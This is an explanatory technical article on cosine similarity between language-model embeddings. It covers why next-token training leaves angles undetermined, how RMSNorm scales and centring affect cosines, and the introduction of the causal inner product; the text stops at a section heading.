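# Cosine similarity and the causal inner product in language-model embedding spaces

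## What is cosine similarity, and why is it the default for comparing embeddings?

Cosine similarity measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Language models represent words, texts and concepts as vectors called embeddings, and the cosine between two embeddings is the usual measure of how similar their meanings are. Search systems use it to rank documents, and researchers who study the internals of language models use it to check whether two directions in a network represent the same concept.

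Words whose vectors have high cosine similarity are often close in meaning. This needs explaining, because learning to predict the next word does not by itself determine the angles between a model's word vectors. The causal inner product, a rival measure, sets angles by the rule that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, should be at right angles. Whether and why the two measures agree depends on simple geometry.

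### The definition, and what leaves a cosine unchanged

A vector is an ordered list of d numbers, its coordinates, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin. The dot product of two vectors u and v multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The length of a vector, written ‖u‖, is the square root of its dot product with itself, which is Pythagoras's theorem in d dimensions. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths:

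cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has length √25 = 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Length has no effect on the cosine. If v becomes (40, 30), the dot product and the length of v both grow tenfold, so the cosine stays at 0.96. Rotating both vectors together has no effect either. A quarter turn takes them to (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), and the dot product is still 24. The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, and rotation can change the terms but not their total. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) shows this with 300-dimensional word vectors, described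 in two coordinate systems that differ by a rotation. The cosine between "ultraviolet" and "light" was 0.485 in both. In one system, a single axis whose top words concern the spectrum contributed 0.296 of the 0.485, while in the other the contributions were small and spread over many axes.

Unlike Euclidean distance, cosine similarity depends on where the origin is. Subtracting (3, 3) from both vectors in the first example gives (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their cosine drops from 0.96 to 0, although the distance between them stays the same.

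Stretching the axes unevenly also changes cosine similarity. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal. Tripling the first coordinate of each gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 8/10 = 0.8. Tripling the second instead gives a cosine of −0.8. So changing the units on one axis can make unrelated vectors look very similar or nearly opposite. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) base their criticism of cosine on this contrast between rotation and rescaling in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*

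We can build the stretching into the inner product, the rule that assigns a number to two vectors and so defines length and angle, instead of applying it to the vectors. If a matrix A does the stretching, the dot product of the stretched vectors Ax and Ay is x'A'Ay, where the prime marks a transpose. Writing M for A'A gives x'My, the general form of an inner product. M must be symmetric and positive definite, which means that every nonzero vector has a positive length. The ordinary, Euclidean dot product is the case where M is the identity matrix, so choosing cosine similarity means choosing one M out of infinitely many.

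For vectors of length one, cosine and Euclidean distance carry the same information. Expand the squared distance:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2cos(u, v)

When vectors are rescaled to length one, the Euclidean distance between them falls as their cosine similarity rises, so the two measures rank any set of pairs identically by closeness. Without the rescaling, the rankings can differ greatly. For example, (0.5, 0.5) is much nearer to (1, 0) than (10, 1) is, but (10, 1) has the higher cosine similarity with (1, 0), at 0.995 compared with 0.707.

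Several other measures also give almost the same results as cosine. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) scored sentence pairs with nineteen measures on nineteen encoders (models that turn a text into a vector). Cosine, the angle between the vectors and the correlation coefficient ordered the pairs almost identically, and their rank correlations with the reference labels never differed by more than 0.0002.

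### How a language model turns text into probabilities

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each. Layers then revise these vectors, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The final layer's output at the last position is the context vector λ(x), where x is the text so far.

Each token y in the vocabulary also has an output vector, its unembedding vector γ(y). The dot product λ(x)'γ(y) is the token's logit, a raw score for y as the next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

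P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)'γ(y)) / [sum over all tokens z of exp(λ(x)'γ(z))]

For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the network to give the token that came next a higher probability.

The choice between any two tokens comes down to the difference between their unembedding vectors, because the shared denominator cancels:

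log [P(y | x) / P(z | x)] = λ(x)'(γ(y) − γ(z))

Doubling the length of the context vector changes the logits to 4, 2 and 0, which raises the leading token's probability from 0.67 to 0.87. A context vector of zero length would give every token the same probability. According to the explanatory forum post *LLM Basics*, the vector's direction determines which token comes next, and its length determines how confident the prediction is.

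The model computes dot products between context vectors and unembedding vectors, and the formula does not include cosine. When people take the cosine of two words, they compare one unembedding vector with another, which the model never does.

### Which vectors people compare

"Embedding" covers several different objects, and a finding about one need not hold for the rest.

- Input token vectors are what the model looks up for each token at the start. They do not depend on context.
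- Unembedding vectors are the γ(y) of the output layer. Some models, GPT-2 among them, have tied embeddings, which means that one matrix serves for both input and output. Many later models learn two matrices. *LLM Basics* gives a reason for the split: the next token is seldom a repeat of the current one, and after a fragment like "Susp" the output should point towards "icious".
- Hidden states are the vectors between the layers, one for each token position. They do depend on context, so the same word has a different hidden state in every sentence. The context vector is the last of them.
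- Sentence embeddings are single vectors for whole texts. They come from pooling a model's hidden states, often by simple averaging, or from a model trained for the purpose.
- Concept directions are the shared direction of differences between word pairs that differ in one concept, such as king and queen. A close relative is the weight vector of a probe, a linear classifier that a researcher trains to detect a concept in hidden states.

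In standard models, the first three kinds have the same number of coordinates. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's language models LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2. Equal dimension makes it possible to compute a cosine between, for example, a probe and an unembedding vector, but this alone does not make the result meaningful. A probe's weights multiply a hidden state to give a score, while a concept direction can be added to a vector, and the cosine formula treats both the same way.

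### Covariance and whitening

Because of the effect of uneven stretching, the shape of a whole set of vectors matters. A set is isotropic if its vectors vary equally in every direction, like points in a round cloud on a sheet of paper. If the cloud is a long, thin ellipse instead, most of the variance lies along one direction and the set is anisotropic.

The covariance matrix, written Σ, describes this shape. If μ is the average of all the points x, then Σ is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)'. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much two coordinates vary together. A tilted ellipse has nonzero off-diagonal entries, while Σ for a round cloud is proportional to the identity matrix.

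Whitening turns the ellipse into a circle. It moves the centre of the cloud to the origin, rotates the cloud until the long axis of the ellipse lies along a coordinate axis, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The covariance matrix is then the identity. Up to a rotation, this maps x to Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the original cloud. Whitening is not unique, since any further rotation keeps the covariance equal to the identity. The choice of rotation doesn't matter here because rotations don't change cosines.

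Suppose the cloud is centred and has standard deviation 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The points (3, 1) and (3, −1) have cosine 0.8. After whitening, they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0 because, measured in standard deviations, they agree on the first axis as much as they disagree on the second. The original 0.8 came entirely from the larger spread along the first axis.

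The dot product of two whitened vectors is (x − μ)'Σ^(−1)(y − μ). The mean μ cancels when we take differences between vectors, which leaves an inner product with M = Σ^(−1). The usual estimate of the causal inner product has this form, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors.

### How cosine became the default

Cosine similarity came into text processing through document search. The SMART system, which Gerard Salton's group at Cornell University began developing in the 1960s, represented each document as a vector with one coordinate per term, holding the number of times the term occurred. It treated a search query as a very short document in the same space. Turney and Pantel (2010), in *From Frequency to Meaning*, describe this approach as arguably the first practical algorithm for extracting meaning from word usage.

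Two documents on the same subject can have count vectors of different lengths. A document with two mentions of "engine" and one of "wheel" has the vector (2, 1). If its text is duplicated, the vector becomes (4, 2). The subject and the vector's direction stay the same, but the Euclidean distance between the two versions is √5. Word vectors that count the contexts a word occurs in have the same problem. Turney and Pantel point out that a frequent word has a long vector and a rare word a short one, even if the two are synonyms. Dividing each vector by its length removes these differences in length.

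There was also some experimental evidence for cosine. Turney and Pantel report that in 2007 Bullinaria and Levy compared it with five distance measures on four word-similarity tasks, and cosine did best overall. But Turney and Pantel also cite experiments by Lee in 1999 in which measures that put more weight on overlapping coordinates seemed to do better. They add that people in document retrieval commonly held that the choice of measure hardly mattered once the vectors were properly normalised.

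Cosine similarity was also quick to compute. When most coordinates are zero, the dot product needs only those where both vectors are nonzero. For larger collections, one form of locality-sensitive hashing approximates the cosines. It draws a set of random vectors and stores, for each text, only the signs of its dot products with them. Two texts whose vectors are at an angle θ get different signs from a random vector with probability θ/180°, so the share of mismatched signs gives an estimate of the angle. Turney and Pantel cite a test with 10,000 random vectors in which the average error in the cosine was 0.016 and the method found over 80% of the ten nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

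Word2vec extended the use of cosine similarity to learned vectors. Mikolov and colleagues introduced it in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). It trains short dense vectors to predict which words occur near each other, rather than counting those occurrences. The paper popularized the observation that the vector for "King" minus the vector for "Man" plus the vector for "Woman" is closest to the vector for "Queen". A follow-up, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), added that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closest to "Paris". Cosine became the standard measure of closeness in such tests, according to the historical sketch in You's *Semantics at an Angle* (2025).

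We know in advance that a count vector's length is a by-product of how much text was counted, which is a reason to ignore it. Word2vec's training objective, however, uses dot products of word vectors rather than cosines, so length and direction both help to fit the data. The reason for ignoring length in word2vec vectors was therefore that cosine worked well in practice.

With sentence encoders, cosine moved into the training itself. The motive was speed. BERT, a text-encoding network that Google released in 2018, could judge how similar two sentences were only by reading both together. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took 49,995,000 runs, about 65 hours on a single graphics processor. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, fine-tuned the network to give each sentence a vector of its own, which cut the job to about 5 seconds for the vectors and a hundredth of a second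 for the cosines. One of their training objectives takes the cosine of two sentence embeddings and penalises its squared distance from a human rating. (Their main training run used a classifier over pairs of sentences instead, and cosine came in only at the comparison stage. Euclidean and Manhattan distance gave them roughly the same results.)

Many later encoders use contrastive losses. For a sentence u, its true match v and a set of candidates v₁ to v_N that includes the match, the common version is

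loss = −log { exp(cos(u, v)/τ) / [sum over i of exp(cos(u, vᵢ)/τ)] }

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates the candidates. This is the softmax again, with cosines in place of logits. An encoder trained this way has cosine as its measure of similarity by design, which is a much stronger position than that of word2vec or an ordinary language model. Suppliers have built on it: You notes that as of April 2025 the embedding services of OpenAI and Google returned vectors already scaled to length one.

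Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, have another reason to use cosine similarity. *LLM Basics* argues that token vectors are better thought of as directions than as points, partly because layer normalisation rescales each hidden state to a standard size before the next computation, so what a layer receives is mostly direction. This is a good argument for hidden states entering a layer, but it doesn't apply to unembedding vectors, whose lengths directly affect the logits.

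Token vectors may vary so little in length that the choice between dot product and cosine doesn't matter much. *LLM Basics* finds that most token vectors in OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, have roughly the same length. The exceptions include very long vectors for unused tokens. In GPT-2, Luisto measured an average length of 3.96 with a standard deviation of 0.44. When lengths differ by about a tenth, dot products and cosines mostly rank tokens in the same order.

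### What the length of a vector carries

The length of a learned word vector carries information about the word. In *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022) studied the skip-gram version of word2vec and found that the squared length of a word's vector tracks how much the word reveals about its surroundings. They compare the distribution of words that occur near the given word with the distribution of words in the whole corpus, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Almost any word can occur near "the", so its divergence is small. A technical term occurs near fewer kinds of words, so its divergence is larger and its vector is longer. The theory also extends to networks with a softmax output layer, including the language models described above.

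The relation between a vector's length and how informative the word is depends on how the model was trained. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) compares two families of training models. In skip-gram with negative sampling, more informative words get longer vectors. In models that treat text as a random walk through the vector space, length grows with frequency, so words like "the" get long vectors. Length is therefore not a reliable sign of importance unless you know how the vector was produced, which is a fair reason to leave it out of a general-purpose measure. The drawback is that cosine similarity treats a vague word and a specific one as identical if their vectors point in the same direction. Steck and colleagues add that in practice the plain dot product sometimes works better than cosine.

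Dividing by length does not remove the effect of word frequency, because frequency evidently affects the directions of the vectors as well as their lengths. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022), Zhou and colleagues examined 2,710 pairs of word uses that share a meaning, so their cosines should all be high. In a regression that controlled for the number of senses, part of speech and whether the two uses had the same form, cosine fell by about 0.0096 with each doubling of the word's frequency. The difference is nearly 0.1 between two words that differ a thousandfold in frequency.

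### What cosine should unrelated vectors have?

A cosine of 0.1 sounds like almost nothing. Whether it is depends on the number of dimensions.

Take two random unit vectors in d dimensions, with every direction equally likely. Because rotation does not affect the cosine, one can turn the space until the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then simply the first coordinate of the second vector. That coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its average is zero. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, so the average square is 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d. (Luisto gives 1/√n as the expected value, which is a slip: the expected value is zero.)

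At d = 4,096, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. The distribution is approximately normal in high dimensions, so about 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.031 and 0.031, which puts them within two degrees of a right angle. A cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero. In two dimensions the standard deviation is 0.71, so a cosine of 0.1 would be unremarkable.

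The calculation assumes that the vectors spread evenly around the origin. If their variance were spread equally over only 100 of the 4,096 directions, the standard deviation would be 1/√100 = 0.1, and the same cosine would again be ordinary. The average cosine also shifts if the vectors are not centred on the origin. Luisto computed the cosines between all pairs of input token vectors in a range of models and found an average of 0.27 for the smallest GPT-2, where 1/√d is 0.036. The average was 0.53 for a compressed version of BERT and only 0.02 for the base version of RoBERTa, a retrained BERT. The average cosine over all pairs is almost exactly the squared length of the average unit vector, so GPT-2's token vectors, scaled to length 1, share a common component of length about 0.52. Most pairs of its tokens therefore have a somewhat positive cosine whether or not their meanings are related.

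Sentence encoders differ from one another in the same way. Tacheny (2026) compared cosines from six encoders with human ratings of sentence pairs on a scale from 0 to 1 in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* All six encoders ordered the pairs about equally well, but pairs with a cosine near 0.8 averaged a human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. Cosines can therefore rank pairs within one model even if their individual values mean very little.

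## Does next-token training determine the angles between vectors?

The next-token training objective does not determine the angles between vectors. It depends only on the probability a model gives to the token that comes next, and infinitely many sets of vectors, with very different angles, produce exactly the same probabilities. Two models can make identical predictions for every text while the cosine between "king" and "queen" is 0.9 in one and −0.9 in the other.

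### Two changes that leave every probability the same

Take a model with context vectors λ(x) and unembedding vectors γ(y), each with d coordinates. Choose any vector β and any invertible d × d matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, undoes. Build a second model by replacing

γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β, and λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x),

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A⁻¹. The logit of token y in the second model is

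(A⁻ᵀλ(x))'(Aγ(y) + β) = λ(x)'A⁻¹Aγ(y) + λ(x)'A⁻¹β = λ(x)'γ(y) + c(x),

with c(x) = λ(x)'A⁻¹β. The first term is the old logit. The second term depends on the text but not on the token, so it multiplies every exponential in the softmax, and therefore also their total, by the same factor exp(c(x)). The factor cancels, and every next-token probability stays as it was. The training loss is computed from those probabilities, so no amount of text could favour one model over the other.

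The cosines do change. With β = 0, the dot product of two unembedding vectors becomes γ(y)'A'Aγ(z), which is the inner product of the old vectors under M = A'A. Every symmetric positive definite M has the form A'A for some A, so choosing A amounts to choosing an inner product, and the training objective has the same value for every choice.

Apart from degenerate cases, no other changes keep the probabilities the same. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem from Roeder and colleagues (2021). If two models of the same dimension give identical probabilities for every text, some A and β turn one into the other, provided that the context vectors span all d dimensions and the differences between unembedding vectors do too. The proof uses the log ratio of two tokens' probabilities, λ(x)'(γ(y) − γ(z)). If z is a fixed reference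 token, and d other tokens have unembedding vectors whose differences from γ(z) are linearly independent, their log ratios give d linear equations with exactly one solution for λ(x). Both models have the same log ratios, so a single linear map takes every context vector in one model to its counterpart in the other. This is called identifiability up to a linear map.

At d = 4,096, the matrix A has 16,777,216 entries, each a degree of freedom. Rotations account for 8,386,560 of these and overall scale for one more, and neither affects cosines. The remaining 8,390,655 degrees of freedom can change the angles between vectors.

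Real models never match exactly, and the theorem does not extend to near matches. Next-token training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and those of the data, and Nielsen and colleagues cite constructions in which two models are arbitrarily close in this divergence although no linear map brings their vectors close together. This can happen because the logits of tokens with tiny probabilities can change a great deal while barely affecting the divergence. The paper bounds the squared distance between two models' logits by a multiple of the divergence, but for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens that multiple is at least 70 million. A divergence of 0.001 would then permit a squared distance of 70,000, so the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

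### Shifting every token vector

Adding the same vector β to every unembedding vector leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but can change the cosines between those vectors, so this shift alone makes any single cosine meaningless. In *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, Nielsen (2026) proves that for any two distinct tokens, some model with the same probabilities has a cosine of 1 between them and another has a cosine of −1.

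For example, the vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a cosine of 1/1.25 = 0.8. Adding (−0.75, −0.75) to every vector in the vocabulary moves the origin to the point halfway between these two tokens. Their vectors become (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), which have a cosine of −1. Adding (−1.5, 0) instead places the origin on the line through both tokens but beyond one of them. Their vectors become (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1), which have a cosine of 1.

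One shift cannot set every pair at will, since β has only d coordinates. It can push all cosines towards 1 together, though: adding (100, 100) to the two original vectors raises their cosine above 0.9999. This bears on the average cosine of 0.27 that Luisto measured between token vectors in the smallest GPT-2. Those vectors are also the model's unembedding vectors, because GPT-2 has tied embeddings, and subtracting their mean would leave every prediction unchanged. (The same matrix supplies the input vectors, but GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each of those, so adding the mean to the position vectors makes up the loss.)

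Subtracting the mean from the unembedding vectors, or centring them, removes the freedom to shift them all by the same vector, so two models that differ only by such a shift have the same centred vectors. TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, has a function for this step. The reason given in its *transformer lens.HookedTransformer* documentation is that the softmax is invariant to shifts.

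Even after centring, cosine does not show which tokens are likely in the same places. Consider a vocabulary of four tokens:

- a = (0.6, 0.8)
- b = (0.6, −0.8)
- c = (−0.6, 0.8)
- d = (−0.6, −0.8)

The four unembedding vectors a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (0.6, −0.8), c = (−0.6, 0.8) and d = (−0.6, −0.8) have mean zero and length 1. The cosine of a and b is −0.28, and that of a and c is 0.28. For the context vector (5, 0), the logits are 3, 3, −3 and −3, so a and b each have a probability of almost one half despite their negative cosine, while c has about 0.001. For the context vector (0, 5), a and c each have almost one half instead. Which tokens are likely together depends on the context vectors that actually occur, and the cosine of two unembedding vectors contains no information about them. Nielsen reaches the same conclusion for centred vectors and for vectors of fixed length.

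### What the cosines of differences determine

A shift has no effect on the difference between two unembedding vectors:

(Aγ(y) + β) − (Aγ(z) + β) = A(γ(y) − γ(z))

Concept directions are built from such differences, so Nielsen's construction does not change them. This matters for the causal inner product, which concerns concept directions rather than single tokens.

The differences between unembedding vectors also determine how a model ranks tokens in a given context. Token y is more probable than z when λ(x)'(γ(y) − γ(z)) is positive, which means the angle between the context vector and the difference is less than 90 degrees. *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability, 2026) proves that the cosines between all pairs of differences determine which rankings a softmax model can produce. The cosines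 between the unembedding vectors are not enough to determine this. For example, if three tokens have unembedding vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the context vector (1, 1) ranks the third token first, with a logit of 2 against 1 for each of the others. Shortening the third vector to (0.5, 0.5) leaves all three cosines unchanged, but the third token's logit is then always the average of the other two, so it can never be the highest except in a tie.

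The result is different for sigmoid classifiers, such as the usual form of word2vec. They decide on each label separately instead of dividing a total probability of 1 among the labels. A label is present when its logit is positive, and there is no shared denominator to cancel a shift common to all the logits. Nielsen and Grivas show that the cosines between the label vectors determine which combinations of labels can occur.

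Both results hold in only one direction. The full set of cosines determines which rankings are possible, but different sets of cosines can give the same rankings, because the matrix A changes the cosines of differences without changing any ranking.

### Stretching the space

Any two vectors that are not parallel can be mapped to any other non-parallel pair by some invertible matrix A. The angle between two such concept directions can therefore be changed to give any cosine strictly between −1 and 1 without changing the model's predictions. For example, if the directions for gender and language are at right angles in one model, there is another model that makes the same predictions in which they are 10 degrees apart.

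Vector differences that are exactly parallel stay parallel under any A and β. For example, if "king" minus "queen" equals "man" minus "woman", the two differences remain equal because A acts on both in the same way. The model's predictions therefore determine whether two differences have a cosine of exactly 1 or −1. In trained models, such differences are only roughly parallel, and A can greatly raise or lower their cosine.

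Next-token training doesn't determine the cosine between an unembedding direction and a context direction either. A acts on differences of unembedding vectors, while A⁻ᵀ acts on context vectors. Suppose a concept has the direction (1, 1) in both spaces, and A triples the first coordinate. The unembedding direction becomes (3, 1) and the context direction becomes (1/3, 1). Their dot product is still 2, but their cosine falls from 1 to 0.6. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the same point about hidden states, where a displacement added to a state and the weights of a probe transform by different rules.

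Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect on small image classifiers by multiplying a trained network's hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse. On handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same and no logit changed by more than about 0.000015, but the cosine between two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the average change was 0.05. In both cases, the overlap between each vector's ten nearest neighbours before and after was about 0.72, measured as shared neighbours divided by all neighbours on either list. Cain reads this as 28% of neighbours changing, but two lists of ten with that overlap share more than eight neighbours, so about 16% changed. These figures show that the effect exists but don't establish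 its general size, because a more uneven matrix would have changed the cosines and neighbours more.

### The same freedom inside Llama

The proof allows the context vectors to be anything, and one might suspect that a real network is less flexible. In Llama, however, the last step before the logits contains a rescaling of exactly this kind. The network takes the final hidden state and applies RMSNorm, which divides the state by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate j by a learned number gⱼ. Write n for the state after the division. The context vector has coordinates gⱼnⱼ, so the logit of token y is

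sum over j of (gⱼnⱼ)γⱼ(y) = sum over j of nⱼ(gⱼγⱼ(y)).

On the right, the learned scale has moved from the context vector to the unembedding vector. This is the same change as in the proof, where A is the diagonal matrix of the gⱼ and β = 0. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives the general formula, which also covers the older LayerNorm.

Suppose d = 2, the scale is (3, 1), and two tokens have the unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). For n = (1, 1), the context vector is (3, 1) and the logits are 4 and 2. Folding the scale into the unembedding vectors changes them to (3, 1) and (3, −1), which give the same logits when multiplied by n directly. But the cosine between the two vectors rises from 0 to 0.8.

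The scale can be very uneven. In the Gemma-2 model that *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examines, the stored weights of the final RMSNorm range from about −1.10 to 81.50. Gemma-2 adds 1 to each weight before use, so the multipliers range from about −0.1 to 82.5.

Researchers follow both conventions. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) folds the scale into Llama-3.1-8B's unembedding matrix and centres it before analysing it. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) does the same to GPT-2 models to remove "parameterization degrees of freedom" before taking cosines. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), TransformerLens folds and centres by default. Two people can therefore report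 different cosines for the same two words in the same Llama model if one uses TransformerLens's defaults and the other reads the weights from the original file.

Folding alone gives only diagonal matrices, but combining it with rotation can give any inner product M. RMSNorm without its learned scale divides a vector by a multiple of its length, which rotation does not change. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing models, uses this to rotate all the hidden states of a transformer and undo the rotation in the neighbouring weights, with no change in output. The scales inside the network must first be absorbed into adjacent weight matrices, as *QuaRot* (2024) does. M stretches space along some set of perpendicular axes. We can rotate the network until those are the coordinate axes, then put the stretching into the unembedding matrix and its inverse into the final scale. The resulting Llama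 has the same outputs, and its ordinary cosines are the ones M gives in the original model. This works when the input and output matrices are separate. Tied embeddings allow fewer such changes, because the unembedding matrix must also serve at the input.

The same freedom limits what an outsider can learn about a model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that recovers a commercial model's unembedding matrix from its outputs, but only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. The paper proves that no attack of this kind on a transformer can recover the matrix exactly.

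RMSNorm does constrain every n to a sphere of radius √d, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Once the scale is folded into the unembedding matrix, any further stretch of the token vectors would need the opposite stretch of n, which would take n off the sphere, so only rotations remain possible. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) use this constraint to identify models. The scale and the unembedding matrix turn the sphere into an ellipsoid in the space of logits, and its shape determines the folded, centred unembedding vectors up to a rotation. Finding that shape takes 8,394,752 outputs at d = 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipsoid of a model with 64 coordinates, and estimated that the same computation for a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years.

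So the outputs of a Llama model determine one set of cosines, those between token vectors with the scale folded in and the mean removed. These cosines are well defined, unlike the raw ones, but that does not make them a measure of meaning. Context vectors lie on a sphere in these coordinates because engineers added a normalisation step to stabilise training, and nothing about language requires it.

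### When a penalty fixes the angles

The training procedure can also determine angles that the predictions leave undetermined. Steck and colleagues show this for matrix factorisation, which recommendation systems use to predict which items a user will like. Each user and each item has a vector, and the predicted score is the dot product of the user's and item's vectors. As in a language model, training fits dot products between two kinds of vector, and people later compute cosines between vectors of the same kind.

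Steck and colleagues compare two ways to keep the model from fitting noise. One adds a penalty on the size of the product of the two matrices that the model learns. Doubling the first coordinate of every item vector and halving the first coordinate of every user vector leaves that product unchanged, so the error and the penalty also stay the same. The cosines between items are therefore arbitrary. When the model has as many coordinates as items, one rescaling that preserves the product makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero.

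The other method penalises the squared lengths of user vectors and item vectors separately. If a coordinate is 1 on both sides, its penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. Doubling one value and halving the other raises the penalty to 4 + 1/4 = 4.25. Minimising the penalty therefore fixes the balance between the two sides and leaves only rotations free. Rotations don't change cosines, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning, and add that penalising the product gave better predictions in earlier experiments.

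A simulation of 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters shows the size of the problem. The vectors fitted to these choices had 50 coordinates. Three rescalings of the vectors, none extreme, left the predictions unchanged but produced very different patterns of cosine similarity between items.

They also suggest comparing users by their predicted scores for all the items instead of by their vectors. In a language model, this would mean comparing two tokens by their logits across many texts. If the token vectors are centred, the dot product of the two lists of logits is γ(y)'Sγ(z), where S is the sum of λ(x)λ(x)' over the texts. Applying any A changes S in a way that leaves this dot product the same. An inner product computed from the model's own vectors can therefore be independent of the arbitrary choice of A, and the causal inner product is another example.

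### Would vectors of length one solve the problem?

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that Steck and colleagues blame the wrong thing. The algebra is correct, Bouhsine grants, but the fault lies in training with dot products and then measuring with cosines. If training itself keeps every item vector at length one, a rescaling of the coordinates would break the constraint, and so the freedom disappears. Rescaling the vectors to length one after training does not help, since cosine already divides by length and the arbitrary stretch is in the directions by then. (PulseAugur, a site with machine-written summaries of research, lists the paper as withdrawn by its author.)

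The central proof has a gap. If rescaled vectors still have length one, a certain sum over the coordinates must be zero for every vector. The proof's next step, that every term is zero, doesn't follow, because positive and negative terms can cancel. For example, with four items at (±1, ±1)/√2, multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 keeps every squared length at (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, but changes the cosine between (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 from 0 to 0.5.

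That example relies on symmetry. With 128,256 tokens and 4,096 coordinates, keeping every token vector at length one means solving 128,256 equations for 4,096 scale factors, and in general only the trivial rescaling satisfies them all. So Bouhsine's conclusion usually holds for rescalings of the coordinates, even though the proof fails.

This does not hold for general matrices, which Bouhsine does not consider. A symmetric matrix M has 8,390,656 free entries at d = 4,096. Requiring every token's vector to have length one gives only 128,256 equations, which leaves at least 8,262,400 independent ways to change M and the angles. If a language model's unembedding vectors had length one but its context vectors were unconstrained, its cosines would be almost as arbitrary as before. Constraining the context vectors, as in the folded Llama, works better because a model can produce far more of them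 than it has tokens.

Bouhsine's argument is strongest for sentence encoders trained with contrastive losses. One network produces both vectors, so any linear map A would have to act on both, and it would change the cosines used in the loss unless it were a rotation. The next-token loss of an ordinary language model does not constrain the angles in this way.

### What remains for the training procedure to decide

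*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, an earlier paper by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, starts from the idea that a measure of similarity between models' representations should not change under transformations that leave the probabilities unchanged. Yao and colleagues hold that if rewriting a network without changing its function changes a quantity, that quantity is a property of how the network is written down rather than of the model. The ordinary cosine between two raw unembedding vectors fails this standard because it can change while the model's probabilities stay the same.

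The rule is sound for claims about what a model computes, but it is not a good reason to expect cosines to be useless, because training does not pick at random among equivalent sets of weights. The initial random weights, the optimiser and weight decay, which is often used, can each favour some choices of A and β over others. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at each step, and Steck and colleagues liken it to their separate penalties. The next-token loss is the same for every choice of A and β, so if a language model's raw cosines follow meaning, these influences must be part of the explanation.

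## What is the causal inner product, and how is it computed?

Next-token training does not determine which inner product to use, so the choice needs another principle. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) base theirs on meaning in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. For example, a word can change its language without changing its gender, so the directions for language and gender should be orthogonal. They estimate the resulting causal inner product of two concept directions u and v as u'Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the model's unembedding vectors.

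### Concepts that can change on their own

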